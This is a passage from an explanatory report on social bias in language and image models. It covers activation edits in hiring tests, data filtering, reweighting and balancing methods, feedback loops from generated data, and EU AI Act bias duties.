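Karvonen and Marks found that editing a model's internal numbers worked better than instructions. They compared the numbers for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women, to find the direction *u* that separates each pair of groups. While the model was running, they then changed its numbers *v* to

*v*′ = *v* − Σ<sub>*d*</sub> (*v* · *u*<sub>*d*</sub> − *b*<sub>*d*</sub>) *u*<sub>*d*</sub>,

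where *d* stands for race or gender and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. After this change, every applicant is at the midpoint on both directions, whatever the name.

After the edit, bias was usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also reduced bias when the CV gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models and by up to 3.7 points in the others. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses GPT or Claude through an API can't apply it.

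This edit makes race harder for the model to detect, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race easier to detect. The two remedies suit different problems. In the hiring test, names clearly reveal race and the model responds to it, so hiding the information helps. In the word-matching test, the model doesn't detect that race is involved, so its learned caution doesn't take effect.

### Evidence from newer models

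The low BBQ scores are from models Anthropic released in 2026, but most of the evidence for hidden or reversed bias is from older models. The newest model in the dialect study is a 2023 version of GPT-4, *Aligned but Blind* covers only Llama 3, and the four models that guessed "male" are small and date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest models in the hiring tests are from 2025. Developers have changed their training since then, so the older results may not apply to current models.

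Other tests suggest that some associations remain. Bolzoni and Capraro tested ten leading chat models in 2026, and the models still mostly guessed the stereotypical gender. Abdullah X's test of Chilean surnames is the best recent evidence that a model can keep an association without acting on it, at least when an application contains enough other information.

GPT-5.5 answers differently about abusing a man and abusing a woman, which suggests that newer models may protect one sex more than the other. But its answers to such an extreme moral question don't show that it would favour women in hiring.

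Repeating the dialect test on current models would be especially useful, because tests that change only names can't detect prejudice against a dialect. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examined 66 tasks using names that suggest a user's gender or race. OpenAI acknowledges that not everyone shares their name and that other information probably affects the answers too. A user's dialect appears in every message, even if they never give a name.

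## Would filtering or rebalancing the data prevent the bias?

Before training, developers can remove harmful items from a corpus, keep only the items they consider high-quality, or balance how often different groups appear and in what roles. All of these methods have reduced some problems, but none has prevented bias altogether, and some filters have added bias of their own. Nobody can look through billions of items, so developers leave most of the decisions to software, which was often trained on the same kind of web data.

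### Removing harmful pictures

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions it had collected to train DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022. Staff defined each category, collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a classifier on them. They improved the classifier in rounds by having people label more pictures. Some were pictures it had flagged, which helped reduce false alarms, and others were similar to harmful pictures, which helped it catch ones it had missed. Staff then ran the finished classifier on the whole collection.

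OpenAI set the classifier to miss as few rule-breaking pictures as possible, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures broke no rules.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced almost only images of men. The filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that web pictures show women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifier may be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same explanations for a later model.

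OpenAI corrected the shift by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture *x* came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the weight

*w*(*x*) = *P*(unfiltered | *x*) / *P*(filtered | *x*).

In OpenAI's example, half of the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs make up a third of what remains. If the classifier receives equal samples from the filtered and unfiltered collections, the probability that a dog picture comes from the unfiltered one is 0.6, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The weight of a cat picture is 0.75. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

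Reweighting the filtered data works only if the classifier is fairly simple. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining picture the same weight, which would not correct the bias, so OpenAI used one that could detect only broad categories.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. But the method only restores the original mix, so if the unfiltered data makes a generator draw mostly male chief executives, the reweighted data will too.

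### Blocking words

Text filters can be much cruder. The makers of C4, a corpus of English pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, dropped every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared versions of the corpus with and without this rule. The rule removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

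Only 31% of a sample of removed pages were on mainly sexual topics. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Among the removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list removed much of what it was meant to remove, but also ordinary discussions of same-sex relationships.

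The word list used to filter C4 removed 42% of the pages that software classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English. The 42% may be inflated, because the software learned these varieties from tweets and could treat some of the listed words, such as a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, as signs of African American English. Even so, only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn that people use the dialect to write about ordinary things.

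Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists. Developers can instead filter pages by web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks 4.6 million websites and scores the words in each remaining address by severity. A medical article that mentions sex could pass this filter if its address looked harmless.

Choosing sources by their bias is another option. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points was only 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and Al Jazeera articles had no gap. However, a source that treats these two groups equally may be biased about other groups, and Dodge and colleagues expect that controlling many biases this way would be very difficult.

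### Keeping the "best" pairs

For image-caption pairs, "high-quality" often means that CLIP gives the picture and caption a high similarity score. LAION used this test. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues applied the same filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp and, like DataComp's makers, kept the top 30%.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with most other identity words. Captions with "Christian" also passed less often, which suggests that prejudice against minorities isn't the only cause.

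The researchers also used face-recognition software to estimate gender and age in about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. There were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Women aged 40 to 69 passed the filter 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 28% for men of the same age. Among people under 20, girls and young women passed more often (24% to 28%) than boys and young men (23%). Some of these groups are small, with only 54 women in their sixties, but overall the filter favoured the groups that were already more common.

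Race didn't follow this pattern. When the team grouped the same faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race, Black faces passed most often and Asian faces least often, although white faces were the most common.

Some groups may appear more often on websites with poor captions, which could help explain why CLIP rejected pictures of them. Hong and colleagues don't claim that it rejected pictures because of who was in them. But CLIP's own associations probably contributed. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned a man, and those containing "queen" passed more often when they mentioned a woman.

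A caption's language also affects whether it passes the filter. CLIP was trained on English captions, and 48% of English captions passed, a higher share than for any other language. Of the image-caption pairs from websites hosted in India, 43% passed, compared with only 10% of those from Japan. The differences between Western and non-Western countries were smaller among English captions alone.

The filter also favours commercial material. About 65% of pairs from stock photo sites passed, probably because customers need accurate descriptions to find pictures. A corpus filtered this way will contain more posed office scenes and fewer family snapshots.

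### The case for filtering less

English-only filters are common partly because they improve scores on popular tests. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) examined the filters' other effects by training models similar to CLIP on 10 billion image-caption pairs, either with English captions only or with captions from all languages, translated into English where necessary. Translation let them include pictures from the whole world without changing the language the model learned.

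| Test | English captions only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption of a COCO photograph | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English filter improved the model's scores on ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The images in both tests come mostly from a few Western countries, so a developer who used only these tests would miss the model's failures on other images. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower. It also recognised 62.4% of household objects from the richest homes but only 29.9% of those from the poorest. The translated data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

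When Pouget and colleagues left the captions untranslated, the gains were smaller, and for household objects the difference was within the margin of error. The best compromise they found was to pretrain on worldwide data and then briefly fine-tune on English data. The resulting model matched the English-only model on the Western tests and kept an advantage on the others. The reverse order worked less well, because models pretrained on English-only data still trailed on the worldwide tests after fine-tuning on more diverse pictures.

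These results concern language more than quality. Wang and colleagues tested the quality filter separately in their 100-billion-pair study. They used CLIP to choose 5 billion English pairs and compared them with 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. The filtered data gave better results on Western tests but worse ones on tests of cultural diversity. Since both sets were in English and equally large, the lower diversity scores must have come from the quality filter. A filter that the team trained on its own web data also reduced cultural diversity.

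Less filtering doesn't remove stereotypes, however. When models trained on the raw data had to label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", they chose "male" about 85% of the time, whether the corpus had 1 billion pairs or 100 billion. Links between gender and occupations didn't weaken with more data either.

Wang and colleagues also tried changing the mix of languages. Seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, together made up only 0.8% of the data, and the team raised each to 1%. Results improved considerably for these languages and fell slightly for the more common ones. Maori had made up 0.001%, so each Maori pair appeared in training about 1,000 times as often. This repetition helps the model learn from the available Maori material but doesn't add new pictures.

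### Balancing groups

The same idea can weaken a link between gender and jobs. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, give each image-caption pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1 and use it to decide how likely the pair is to stay in the corpus. Let *s* be 1 if a picture shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, let *y* be 1 if the picture or caption indicates a nurse and 0 otherwise, and let π be the share of women that the developer wants. The weights have to satisfy

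|*E*[*q*(*s* − π)]| ≤ ε<sub>1</sub> and |*E*[*q*(*s* − π)*y*]| ≤ ε<sub>2</sub>,

where *E* is the average over the corpus and the two ε are small tolerances. The condition on the left brings the overall share of women close to π, and the one on the right does the same among nurses.

In the invented corpus of 4,000 pictures of women and 6,000 of men, 160 women and 40 men are nurses. To balance it exactly by dropping pictures, a developer could keep at most 40 nurses and 3,840 other people of each gender, which is 78% of the corpus but only 40% of the nurses. "Nurse" would then have a PMI of zero for both genders, so an ideal CLIP would no longer link it to either. However, the model would have fewer examples from which to learn what a nurse looks like.

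Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could keep 90% of their real data. To test the result, they showed a model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a particular job. The table shows how much more often the model chose one gender than the other, for the job where this gap was largest.

| Photo collection | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
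| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, the model chose one gender 69% of the time before balancing and 65% after. Balancing therefore removed between about an eighth and a quarter of the gap, and the researchers conclude that it isn't enough by itself.

Indirect associations are one likely reason. Even if a corpus contains as many female pilots as male ones, a model may still link pilots with men, because cockpits look like machinery and other pictures link machinery with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to remove such links by also balancing gender across related things, such as computers and briefcases. This made models less likely to prefer "man" for pictures that gave no evidence of gender, but it made the balancing less effective for occupations, probably because the software couldn't meet so many conditions at once. The models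 in the table used this broader version, so balancing occupations alone might have reduced their gaps further.

When the data is balanced also matters. A general preference for "man" depended mostly on the last data used in training, so balancing the data for only the final 10% of training largely corrected it. Links between gender and jobs changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. To reduce these links, developers would do better to balance the corpus from the start than to rely on later fine-tuning, although Wang and Russakovsky found that a small set of fine-tuning examples can correct a simpler bias.

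Balancing had mixed effects on overall performance. It removed many pictures of people, which improved scores on tests that mostly show objects and lowered them on tests that match captions to scenes with people. For the models in the table, which used a newer design and quality-filtered data, balancing slightly improved both kinds of score, including a rise from 77.0% to 77.5% on ImageNet. But the quality filter may itself have excluded some groups.

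Developers can also improve the balance while removing duplicates, which many already do to save money. Slyman, Lee and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M in *FairDeDup*. A standard program sorted the pictures into 50,000 clusters, found groups of near-identical pictures in each, and kept one picture per group, which halved the dataset. Their version instead kept the picture that best matched whichever kind of person was least represented in the cluster so far. It used 110 descriptions of people that combined age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity.

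| Measure | Full dataset | Standard removal | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap in recognising an occupation | 30.3 points | 34.6 points | 29.8 points |
| Largest gap between middle-aged and older people | 25.2 points | 24.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Average gap between middle-aged and younger people | 6.3 points | 5.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Correct answer among the top five on ImageNet | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

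Standard deduplication increased the largest gender gap, and FairDeDup returned it to roughly its original size. FairDeDup also greatly reduced the largest gap for older people, but the average gap for younger people grew. Improving one kind of balance can therefore worsen another. Similarly, removing gender bias from DebiasCLIP may have strengthened its racial associations.

All these methods rely on software to infer who is in each picture, and the software can be wrong. Slyman and colleagues use CLIP for this, so what CLIP has learned about how people look affects which pictures are kept. Other software has similar problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which commercial programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A developer who balanced a corpus with such labels could end up with far fewer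 Black women than the label counts indicated.

### Clues that remain

If a model links women with kitchens, a developer might try to hide people's gender by covering or blurring them in the training images. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues tested how much gender information would remain. They altered the images in COCO in various ways and trained a program to tell those labelled female from those labelled male. The scores are AUC values, so guessing would give 50%.

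| What the program could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person's outline | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The person's pose, with size and position removed | 58.0% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

A classifier given only the three numbers for an image's average colour could predict whether it showed a man or a woman better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the men in COCO are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. COCO contains more men than women, but balancing the number of each gave similar results.

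A score of 58% is only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers don't claim that every such clue leads to unfair treatment. But a model can combine many weak clues, and a developer can't delete them all without destroying the picture. For example, a program that identifies sports needs the grass to be visible. The researchers examined an existing method for hiding gender and found that 76.8% of what it removed came from the surroundings rather than the person. They recommend using training methods that account for group differences and reporting test results separately for each group.

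Filtering or reweighting the data cannot add information that captions leave out, so Kamath and colleagues paid annotators to describe where things were.

### Model-made data in later corpora

A corpus balanced this year may not stay balanced after the next crawl. People publish text and pictures made by models, crawlers collect them, and later models learn from them. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages containing AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

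*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) measured the effects of training image generators on generated medical images. Men made up 53% of the authentic images but 70% of the images from the fourth generation. The patients' ages also narrowed to around 60. According to the paper, diagnostic software trained on such images would work less well for women, young adults and elderly people.

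The web also keeps receiving new human material, which limits the effect. Suppose that a share *a* of every new corpus comes from the previous model, that this model raises men's share by *g* percentage points, and that men make up *h* percent of the human material. Men's share of the corpus then settles at

*m* = *h* + *ga* / (1 − *a*).

With *h* = 53 and *g* = 4, close to the average rise per generation in the medical study, men's share settles at about 54% if models produce a quarter of the corpus, 57% if they produce half, and 65% if they produce three-quarters. Without any human material, the share keeps rising. This calculation assumes that each model exaggerates by the same amount, which real models may not do.

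Bias doesn't always grow. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) found that the change depends on the dataset, the model's design and the generator's quality. Bias can also shift towards different groups. The medical images had shifted towards men, but in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), where models took turns drawing and describing people without any retraining, the people increasingly appeared young, female and light-skinned.

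A developer can limit the loop by keeping older human data and adding new material from outside the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends adding outside data and checking for loops.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has different rules for general-purpose models and the systems built on them. Providers of the models must publish the training summaries mentioned earlier, which reveal little about bias.

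The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Article 10 requires their providers to examine the data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

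The amendments also make some bias checks easier. To find out whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, a company needs data about ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. A new Article 4a allows companies to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary, though it doesn't oblige anyone to check for bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a company must show that artificial or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, protect the sensitive data and limit its reuse, and delete it once the bias is corrected. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the permission now covers providers and users of all AI systems and models, not just high-risk ones.

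Companies also lack final technical standards for meeting the duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* listed the European standards on bias and on data quality as drafts, with public consultations expected in September 2026.

From December 2027, a company that fine-tunes a pretrained model to rank job applicants will have to check its own training examples for bias. It usually won't be able to check the web data the model was pretrained on, because few developers let outsiders inspect that data.
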